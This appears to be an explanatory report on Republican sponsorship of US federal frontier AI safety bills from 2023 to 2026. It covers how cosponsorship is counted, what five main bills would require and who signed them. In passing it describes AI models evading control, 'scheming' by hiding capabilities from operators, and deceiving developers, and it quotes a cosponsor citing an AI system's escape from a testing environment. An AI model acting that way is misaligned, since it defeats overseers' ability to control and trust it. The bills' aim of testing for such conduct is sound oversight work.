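# Republican sponsorship of federal frontier AI safety bills, 2023–2026

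## What counts as a frontier AI safety bill, and how is Republican support measured?

Federal frontier AI safety bills are proposals in the United States Congress that address the most capable general-purpose AI models and the large-scale harm they might cause. Some would have a government office test the models, while others would require developers to report on them, create a body to oversee them, or order a study of how a model might contribute to mass casualties. Lawmakers usually call these systems frontier models and define them by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's spending or revenue.

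Republicans have held the House since January 2023, and the Senate and the White House since January 2025, so no frontier AI safety bill can become law without them. There is dispute over whether bills presented by their sponsors as national security measures drew more Republicans than other bills, and whether Republicans who sponsored or cosponsored bills under a Democratic president continued to do so under a Republican one. Answering either question requires a list of bills, a method for counting sponsors and cosponsors, and some idea of how much support sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill indicates.

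### How a bill gets its names

A bill's sponsor is the member of the House or Senate who introduces it. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025) explains the House rules. When several representatives submit a bill together, the first one named is the sponsor and the rest are cosponsors. Members who sign on the day of introduction are original cosponsors. Others may join until every committee with the bill has reported it back to the House or lost control of it. The House has not limited the number of cosponsors since 1979.

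A bill normally gets its number and goes to one or more committees on the day of introduction. After that, the sponsor can change the text, even slightly, only through the amendment process or by introducing a new bill, which is one reason a single proposal can appear under several numbers.

A House cosponsor can withdraw by announcing it on the floor, without anyone's consent. The sponsor decides when to send new names to the clerk, so the date listed beside a name may be later than the date the member agreed to sign. A count of signers is therefore accurate only as of the date of the record used.

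Senate practice is similar, except that a bill written by a committee may have no cosponsors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills*. Members can sponsor or cosponsor bills only in their own chamber, so supporters in both chambers often arrange a companion bill, which has the same or nearly the same text but its own number, sponsor and cosponsors.

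A discussion draft is bill text that a member releases for comment without introducing it, so it has no number, committee or sponsor in the official record, even if a press release names members who support it. A Republican who circulates a draft has taken a public and sometimes important step, but it can't be counted as sponsorship.

### The three Congresses

Each Congress lasts two years. Bills that have not become law by the end lapse, so a member who still wants one must reintroduce it. The years 2023–2026 cover two Congresses, the 118th and the 119th. The 117th, which preceded them, serves as a baseline.

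| Congress | Dates | House | Senate | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th | January 3, 2021 – January 3, 2023 | Democratic | Democratic from January 20, 2021 (50–50, with the vice president's casting vote) | Trump (R) to January 20, 2021, then Biden (D) |
| 118th | January 3, 2023 – January 3, 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Biden (D) |
| 119th | January 3, 2025 – January 3, 2027 | Republican | Republican | Biden (D) to January 20, 2025, then Trump (R) |

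Democrats held both chambers in the 117th Congress, which ended in January 2023 (Congressional Record, 2023). The most important change for Republican sponsors came in January 2025, when their party took the Senate, Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and John Thune succeeded Mitch McConnell as Senate Republican leader. Members can still add their names to bills until the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, so any total for it is provisional.

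### Which bills count

A bill counts as a frontier AI safety bill if a main provision concerns at least one of these matters:

- evaluating frontier models
- reporting on frontier models
- an office to oversee them, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model

A provision is a main one if the bill would lose a central purpose without it. A passing reference to AI safety in the findings does not qualify, nor does one section of a defense bill that runs to several thousand pages, because the sponsors signed that bill for other reasons. Whether a bill counts does not depend on what it would require of developers.

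A bill that requires chatbot companies to verify ages or keep sexual content away from minors concerns AI and safety, but it does not count as a frontier AI safety bill. It addresses harm to individual users, and it applies to a product regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. It would count if it also required testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

A chip export bill doesn't count either, because its operative text controls hardware sales and doesn't require anyone to examine or report on a model. This applies even if its sponsors argue that advanced AI in Chinese hands would be catastrophic. Many Republicans support export controls, so including these bills would make the party look more active on AI safety, but nearly all of the difference would come from China policy.

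Federal procurement bills are harder to classify. A bill that tells agencies to buy "unbiased" or American-made AI does not count as a frontier AI safety bill. A bill that bars agencies from buying a frontier model until a government office has tested it for catastrophic risks does count, because the testing is a main provision and the purchasing rule enforces it.

Whistleblower bills are the hardest to classify. They protect employees who disclose wrongdoing, and most have nothing to do with AI models. This report counts a bill if it protects disclosures about dangers or security failures in advanced AI systems, because it then helps company insiders report on those systems. A narrower definition of "reporting," limited to what developers must report, would exclude such a bill and any Republican sponsors or cosponsors.

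The same reasoning applies to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. A bill that preempts state AI laws counts if it also includes federal testing or reporting, but not if it only stops states from regulating AI.

### Three measures of support

*Distinct Republican signers* is the number of different Republicans who sponsored or cosponsored at least one bill that counts. A senator who signs five of these bills is counted once. For scale, the House and Senate together had about 270 Republicans at the start of both the 118th and 119th Congresses.

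*Republican-led bills* is the number of bills with a Republican sponsor. Each numbered bill counts separately, so a proposal with a companion makes two.

*Republican share of signers* is the number of Republican signatures divided by all signatures, with the sponsor's included.

Measures of Republican support can give opposite results, because one Congress can have more Republican-sponsored bills than another but fewer Republicans signing them. Suppose two Congresses each have three bills. In Congress X, one Republican sponsors all three, and each has a single Democratic cosponsor. In Congress Y, Democrats sponsor all three, each bill has 12 Democratic and four Republican signers, and no Republican signs more than one bill.

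| Invented case | Distinct Republican signers | Republican-led bills | Republican share of signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress X | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Congress Y | 12 | 0 | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Y includes twelve times as many Republicans as X, but their share is half as large and none of them wrote a bill. These figures could be used to claim either that Republican support surged or that it collapsed. Republican support in X depends on one member's persistence and would end if that member retired.

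*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman 2022) uses the proportion of cosponsors from the other party rather than a raw count, because the count rises with the number of bills a member introduces and because bills pick up signers as they advance. It calculates the proportion for each bill, then averages across a member's bills, leaving out the sponsor and any bill without cosponsors. Averaging can mislead when there are only a handful of bills. Suppose one Republican introduces a bill alone, and a second bill has two Republicans among 20 signers. If sponsors count as signers, the two shares average 55 percent, although only three of the 21 signatures are Republican. Pooling the signatures gives about 14 percent. Pooling is the better choice for small groups of bills, although one bill with a very long list of cosponsors can dominate the result.

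### What a cosponsor's signature signals

Kessler and Krehbiel (1996), in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, studied when House members cosponsored bills in 1993–1995. The timing fitted better with members signaling to one another than with members advertising to constituents. Earlier research had treated cosponsorship, which takes little effort, as a way for members to show voters at home where they stand. If members are mainly signaling to one another, early signatures are the most informative, which is a reason to count original cosponsors separately from members who join months later.

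Interest groups also influence which members cosponsor a bill early. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) argue that members rely on these groups' endorsements when they have to take a position on a subject they know little about, as they often do. Few members of Congress have a technical background in AI, so a Republican's name on an AI bill may partly reflect which groups contacted that office first. Box-Steffensmeier et al. also find that bills with more cosponsors are more likely to pass.

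The Congressional Research Service cautions that cosponsoring a Senate bill is not the same as voting to pass it. But Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, studied every House cosponsorship decision from 1989 to 2005 and concluded that cosponsoring works as a commitment. Members rarely go back on it when the bill comes to a vote, and colleagues punish those who do by withholding support from those members' own bills.

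The exceptions, in which members vote against bills they cosponsored, are directly relevant to a change of party leadership. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* (Kirkland and Harden 2016) found these reversals most likely when a member's constituents and party leaders wanted different things. In 2010 six Republican senators voted against a commission on the federal debt that they had cosponsored, after McConnell came out against it. In May 2014 the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a surveillance bill, by 303 to 121, and 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted no. Leaders sometimes rewrite a bill before the vote, so a cosponsor who votes no may be rejecting text they never signed. The evidence on majority parties is mixed. In the state legislatures that Kirkland and Harden studied, the effect was stronger for majority members, but in the U.S. House of 2011–2013,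 reversals among the Republican majority showed no link to how extreme a member's district was.

The larger weakness is that most bills never get a vote. Harbridge (2010) compared House votes with cosponsor lists and found that voting had become far more partisan since the 1970s while the lists had not. She attributes the gap to party leaders, who choose which bills reach the floor. Bipartisan cosponsorship of an AI bill is therefore not unusual, and it is weak evidence of whether Republican leaders would allow a vote. Still, Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that from 1973 to 2016, members of Congress who drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party got more of their legislation through, whether they were in the majority or the minority. This finding covers all the bills a lawmaker sponsors in a two-year Congress, so it cannot predict whether one bill will pass.

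### The baseline from 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act was the forerunner in the 117th Congress. Rob Portman (R-Ohio) introduced it as S. 4488 on June 23, 2022, with Gary Peters (D-Michigan) as original cosponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days and send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, including expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years. It would then have required a report on whether the government could keep operating through a catastrophe, a strategy for feeding and sheltering the population, and a national exercise to test that strategy.

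The bill, S. 4488, covered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and "emerging technologies", without mentioning AI by name. But in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman warned of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence". On a strict reading, S. 4488 fails the inclusion rule because no main provision concerns AI models. It is useful as a comparison because it shows what Republicans would support on catastrophic risk before 2023.

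John Cornyn of Texas was the only other Republican to sign on to the bill, joining on August 6, 2022, along with the Democrat Maggie Hassan, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (December 13, 2022). The committee had approved an amended version by voice vote on August 3. Four Republicans were present, including Mitt Romney of Utah and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who both later introduced AI bills. A voice vote doesn't record individual positions, so it doesn't count here as support from any of the four. The bill was also easy to support because it put no duties on private companies.

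LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US SB4488* (2022) lists H.R. 8574 as an identical House companion. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) says the House bill was introduced on July 28, 2022, and lists one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor.

S. 4488 reached the Senate calendar but died in the chamber, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). A revised version became law as part of the annual defense bill, H.R. 7776, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2022 (White House, 2022). Someone who checked only the record of S. 4488 would wrongly conclude that the proposal failed. AIP's *FY23 NDAA* explains that Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass every year, and that lawmakers often use it to carry legislation for other agencies. A vote for it therefore cannot count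 as a vote for the few pages on catastrophic risk.

The version in the U.S. Code is weaker than Portman's original. It creates no interagency committee and gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority beyond coordinating the assessment with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the work. The first report was due within a year, with another every ten years. AI was added at the next stage, when RAND, a research organization working for the department, carried out the assessment and included AI among the six risks it covered (RAND, 2024).

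As of December 13, 2022, two of S. 4488's four signers were Republicans, including its sponsor. Portman had not run for re-election and left the Senate in January 2023.

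## What would the main bills require of AI developers?

Portman's bill put no duties on private companies. Later AI bills range from setting up a center for voluntary testing to letting an official block a product's release, so Republicans who sponsor different bills may be supporting very different levels of regulation.

Three of the five main bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. The other two set no computing threshold. Developers can estimate the amount of computing before training ends, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

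### Duties that depend on how a system is used

John Thune (R-South Dakota) introduced the earliest of the five bills, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), on November 15, 2023. The law-firm summary *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce New AI Transparency Legislation* (Inside Global Tech, 2023) said it appeared to be one of the first bills with specific text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

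The duties in S. 3312 depend on what a system is used for, not on the size of the model. The introduced text, archived online by AGORA as *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), defines a high-impact system as one built specifically to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. A critical-impact system is one used for decisions about collecting biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. Systems used only by the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt.

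In both cases the system must also pose a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or safety. Under the bill's definition, the harm to individuals must be severe, intense, lasting and likely. Read literally, the definition excludes unlikely catastrophes, the main concern of the later bills.

Deployers, the organizations that use or operate the systems, would do most of the reporting. They would send the Secretary of Commerce a report before putting a high-impact system into use and every year afterward, covering the system's purpose, the data it processes, its testing and the plans for monitoring it. Companies with critical-impact systems would certify for themselves that they met Commerce Department standards, according to DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the department,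 would recommend safeguards to other federal agencies, according to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023). Larger websites and apps that use generative AI would have to tell their users so, starting 180 days after enactment.

A deployer that failed to file a report would have 15 days after a notice from the Secretary to submit it before the Secretary could take enforcement action. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted to remove this grace period and tie the maximum fines to a company's receipts. It also wanted the critical-impact category to include advanced general-purpose AI, and the Secretary to be able to keep a system from the public if the company's own reports showed an unacceptable risk. Later bills covered general-purpose models, and two of them would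 let officials stop a release.

The bill's table of contents lists no section on preemption and no sunset (a date when a law's provisions expire). All of this describes the bill as introduced. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the entire text when it reported the bill on December 18, 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, 2024).

S. 3312 narrowly meets the inclusion rule. It centers on testing, reporting and certification, and it directs NIST to develop methods for detecting anomalous behavior in AI systems. But it covers a frontier model only when someone uses that model for one of the listed purposes.

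### Voluntary standards and testing

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act has appeared in two Congresses. The Senate Commerce Committee reported the first version, S. 4178, on the same day as Thune's bill, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Todd Young (R-Indiana) introduced the second, S. 3952, in 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would direct NIST to establish CAISI within 90 days. CAISI already exists, so the main change would be to give it a basis in statute, which would prevent an administration from closing it without Congress. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

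Developers would have no obligations, and CAISI would work from public information and whatever companies chose to provide. It would support voluntary technical standards for testing trained models, the data used to train them and the computing infrastructure behind them. Within 180 days, NIST would form a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups, and consult it at least quarterly.

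The bill covers some of the same subjects as the stricter bills. Within a year, the Commerce and Energy departments would start a testbed program in which government laboratories and private partners run repeatable tests on AI systems. The tests would focus first on security vulnerabilities, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of this work could be done in classified facilities at the national laboratories.

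Companies would have some reason to cooperate because material they marked as confidential would be exempt from public records requests and visible only to the company and CAISI. A company that expected a bad result could still decline without penalty under the bill. The bill gives NIST no new enforcement authority and bars entities controlled by certain foreign governments from using the center's resources. The table of contents lists no preemption or sunset section.

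### A federal office that could block a release

Mitt Romney (R-Utah) introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days. Its head, a new under secretary, would need national security experience and Senate confirmation.

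The bill covers a model if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Coverage does not depend on the developer's revenue or size.

The new office would have a year to write its rules, which would work in this order:

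1. During development and training, the developer follows the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also follows separate cybersecurity standards that protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run the model.
2. Before release, the developer runs an evaluation that the office has designed and sends in the results with a written notice.
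3. The under secretary may then open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit the release.

The evaluation would compare the model with a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. A model would add little to the baseline if it only repeated information already available in a library, but a lot if it helped a novice complete a step where novices usually fail.

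The office could require tests only for the five listed threats. Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, would count only if it took the form of one of those threats. This limit would keep the office out of disputes about bias or speech, but it would also exclude some of the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers most.

The bill prohibits releasing a model that the under secretary has rejected, but it doesn't expressly prohibit releasing one that is still under review. The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap through regulations on timelines, which the bill allows. A developer whose model was rejected could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary, with a 90-day limit on each.

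Violating any requirement of S. 5616 could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would also require sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centers to report those facilities. The reporting threshold is 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full theoretical speed. The bill has no sunset or preemption clause.

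### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced on September 29, 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold but puts the Department of Energy in charge. Under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over its model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these requirements.

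The program would test for a much wider set of dangers than Romney's office would. These include loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its operators by hiding its capabilities or trying to get around their oversight. The program would also test for significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which is harder to measure in a laboratory.

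The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, it includes a chatbot that answers in French after a user asks for English. This breadth has little effect on developers while the program only collects data, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later attached penalties to the results.

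Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is broadly right that S. 2938 would force developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market, but the department would have no power to fail a model. To release a model, a developer would only have to participate in the testing. It would get a formal report on the risks found, with recommended containment measures, and could then release the model even if the findings were alarming. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not state whether "participate" means waiting for the result, so the department could delay a release for months or treat enrollment as enough.

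Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. Romney's bill makes $1 million a day the maximum, so an official enforcing it could impose only a token fine.

The larger purpose of S. 2938 is to prepare for permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and update it every year. The program would also develop options for responding if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no clause preempting state law.

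### Tiers, licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the longest and most detailed of the five bills. Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it was referred to committee the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9, 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the 10^26 threshold and counts any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification toward the total. It then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, both measured over the preceding 36 months and including affiliated companies. A developer must pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

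| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties, added to those of the tier above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; annual outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

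The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in numbers. The risk must be foreseeable, and it must be that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
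- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

**Frameworks and audits.** A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, protects model weights and decides whether to release models or use them internally. It would have to do so within a year of enactment or 90 days of reaching the tier, whichever came later. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check compliance every year.

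Smaller frontier developers would not have to write a framework. Their reports on new models would have to include any risk assessments made under a framework, so a small company without one might report a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions but not its catastrophic risks.

**Verifiers.** A licensed verifier would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The verifier would report at least every six months. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date.

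The bill's weak point is that each company would choose its own verifier, so a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and would revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. It also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That immunity should attract firms to the work, but it removes one of the usual pressures to do it carefully.

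A company that received a poor assessment would have to respond in writing and publish a summary, but the assessment alone would not stop a release. The under secretary's regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory. The fines in the verification section, up to $1 million per violation per day, would apply to conduct such as refusing access or failing to report, not to a poor assessment.

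**Incident reports.** A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement.

The reports would be confidential. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Erin Houchin (R-Indiana) cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the under secretary and any state attorney general who opted in would learn of such an escape, but the annual report to Congress would contain only anonymized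 totals.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is broader than the power in S. 5616, which doesn't cover development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if the danger left no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring ten years in prison.

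The same section would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued for that reason. The AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 proposal, also concerns shutting down dangerous models, as its title indicates.

**Preemption.** Of the three bills with a 10^26 threshold, only H.R. 9925 would preempt state law. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic cosponsor, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect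 minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

The ban on state rules would protect more companies than the federal duties would cover. It would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, and its incident-reporting clause would cover ordinary security incidents as well as catastrophic ones. A state therefore could not require incident reports from a developer below the 10^26 threshold, even though that developer would not have to report incidents to the federal government either. The ban has no sunset clause, so it would last until Congress repealed it.

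### One release under five bills

Suppose a developer wants to release a general-purpose chatbot to the American public on March 1. The chatbot runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, the developer has had $6 billion in gross revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. Suppose also that each bill is already law, with its offices open and its rules in force.

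**Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952).** The bill would not require developers to contact anyone before releasing a model. They could invite CAISI to examine the model first, but would not have to act on its findings.

**Thune's bill (S. 3312)** would not require the developer to file a report on a high-impact system, because the model isn't built specifically for decisions about loans, jobs or any other listed subject. The developer would have to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with generative AI. If a bank later built a loan-approval system on the model, the bank would become the deployer of what may be a high-impact system, and its report to the Secretary would have to identify the model.

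Under Hawley's bill (S. 2938), a developer planning to launch a model on March 1 must already be in the Energy Department's program and have supplied whatever the department requested, possibly including the model's weights. A developer that has done both can argue that it may launch even if tests are still running. A developer that launches without taking part and keeps the model on the market for 30 days owes at least $30 million.

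Under **Romney's bill (S. 5616)**, a developer's duties begin during training, with the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards. The developer must then run the official evaluation and submit the results. If, for example, the under secretary accepts its notice on March 1 and opens a review, the review must finish by May 29, and the developer must hear the result within five days after it ends. A cautious company would wait for the result, delaying a March launch until June. If the under secretary opens no review, the launch can go ahead.

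Under the **FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)**, these figures make the company a very large frontier developer, so it should already have a published framework, an auditor, a registration and a licensed verifier. It must publish its report on the new model by March 1, but it doesn't need permission to launch.

The company's obligations would continue after the launch. It would have 14 days after receiving the verifier's assessment to tell the verifier how it will respond, and 30 days to report to the under secretary and publish a summary. If staff conclude that someone has copied the weights, the company would have to report it within 72 hours. If the Secretary serves a provisional order, the company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. Until then, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional claims.

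The company's revenue averages about $5.5 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take 18 percent of it. The same fine would take less than 2 percent of the revenue of a developer with ten times the revenue. None of the three bills with a 10^26 threshold ties its fines to revenue.

Only the FRONTIER Act would treat the company differently if its finances changed. With $3 billion in revenue instead of $6 billion, it would drop to the middle tier and would not need a verifier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million would be in the lowest tier because its revenue is too low. It might own one of the most capable models and have no duty to write a risk framework, though the emergency power would still apply to it. Romney's and Hawley's bills would treat all of these companies alike, which closes that loophole but also imposes the full requirements on small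 companies.

None of the three bills would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, however dangerous it proved to be. This problem would grow if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing. No agency could fix it alone. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Department could only recommend a new definition to Congress. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could propose one, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it.

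### From voluntary to binding

The table ranks the five bills by how much control the government would have over an ordinary release. Romney's bill is the most binding by that measure, because an official could reject a model based on its test results. If the bills were ranked by emergency powers, the FRONTIER Act would come first, because only it would let the government halt development and internal use.

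| Bill, from voluntary to binding | Who is covered | What must happen | Who decides | Penalty | Sunset | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952, 2026) | No developer has duties | Nothing; testing is optional | The company | None | No such section | No such section |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312, 2023, as introduced) | Systems used for listed decisions; larger platforms with generative AI | Reports before use and annually; self-certification; notice to users | Companies certify themselves; Commerce enforces | Civil penalties; 15 days to fix a missed report or user notice | No such section | No such section |
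| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | A public report by the release date; frameworks, audits and verifiers for larger developers | The company, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | None | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Participation in federal testing before release | The company, once it is participating | At least $1 million a day | Seven years | None |
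| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616, 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that also meet capability and access tests | Evaluation and notice before release; possible 90-day review | Commerce, which may prohibit the release | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison | None | None |

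## Which Republicans sponsored these bills in 2023 and 2024?

At least 15 Republicans, 11 of them senators, sponsored or cosponsored a frontier AI safety bill in the 118th Congress. Neither chamber held a floor vote on any of the ten bills they backed. Only Mitt Romney's S. 5616 would have let an official stop the release of a model, and one other Republican cosponsored it.

### The bills and their Republican signers

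Republicans in the table signed on when the bill was introduced unless marked "later". The last two bills are listed because they would qualify under a looser rule, but they are not counted in the totals.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor | Republican signers | Main provision | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2346, Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to AI Threats Act | July 2023 | Budd (R) and Markey (D), launched jointly | Budd | Catastrophic risk: a federal response strategy | No committee vote |
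| S. 2399, AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | July 19, 2023 | Markey (D) | Budd | Catastrophic risk: a federal assessment | Referral to committee, July 19, 2023 |
| H.R. 4702, House companion to S. 2399 | July 2023 | Eshoo (D) | Crenshaw | Same as S. 2399 | No committee vote |
| S. 3162, TEST AI Act | October 30, 2023 | Luján (D) | Thune, Blackburn, Risch | Government testing of AI systems | Senate calendar, December 17, 2024 |
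| S. 3312, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | November 15, 2023 | Thune (R) | Thune, Wicker, Capito; Lummis (later) | Testing, reporting and certification | Committee report, December 18, 2024 |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | April 18, 2024 | Cantwell (D) | Young, Blackburn; Wicker and Rounds (later) | A federal testing institute | Committee report, December 18, 2024 |
| S. 4769, VET AI Act | July 24, 2024 | Hickenlooper (D) | Capito | Voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators | Committee report, December 18, 2024 |
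| H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | September 9, 2024 | Obernolte (R) | Obernolte, Lucas; two others (later) | A federal center for AI evaluation and safety | Committee approval, September 11, 2024 |
| H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | September 20, 2024 | Ross (D) | Obernolte | A study of voluntary incident reporting | Committee approval, September 25, 2024 |
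| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 19, 2024 | Romney (R) | Romney, Moran | An office that could block a release | Introduction |
| *Not counted:* H.R. 2894, Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | April 26, 2023 | Lieu (D) | Buck; Mooney, Ciscomani, Nunn and Molinaro (later) | A ban on autonomous nuclear launch | Referral to committee, April 26, 2023 |
| *Not counted:* H.R. 4223, National AI Commission Act | June 20, 2023 | Lieu (D) | Buck; Wittman, Nunn, Molinaro and Fitzpatrick (later) | A national commission on AI | Referral to committee, June 20, 2023 |

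The lists for S. 2346, H.R. 4702, S. 3162 and H.R. 9720 date from introduction, so they would omit anyone who joined later. The list for S. 4769 dates from after the committee vote in July 2024. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* counts three Republican cosponsors on H.R. 9497 without naming them. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9497* (2024) lists one of them, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, as an original cosponsor.

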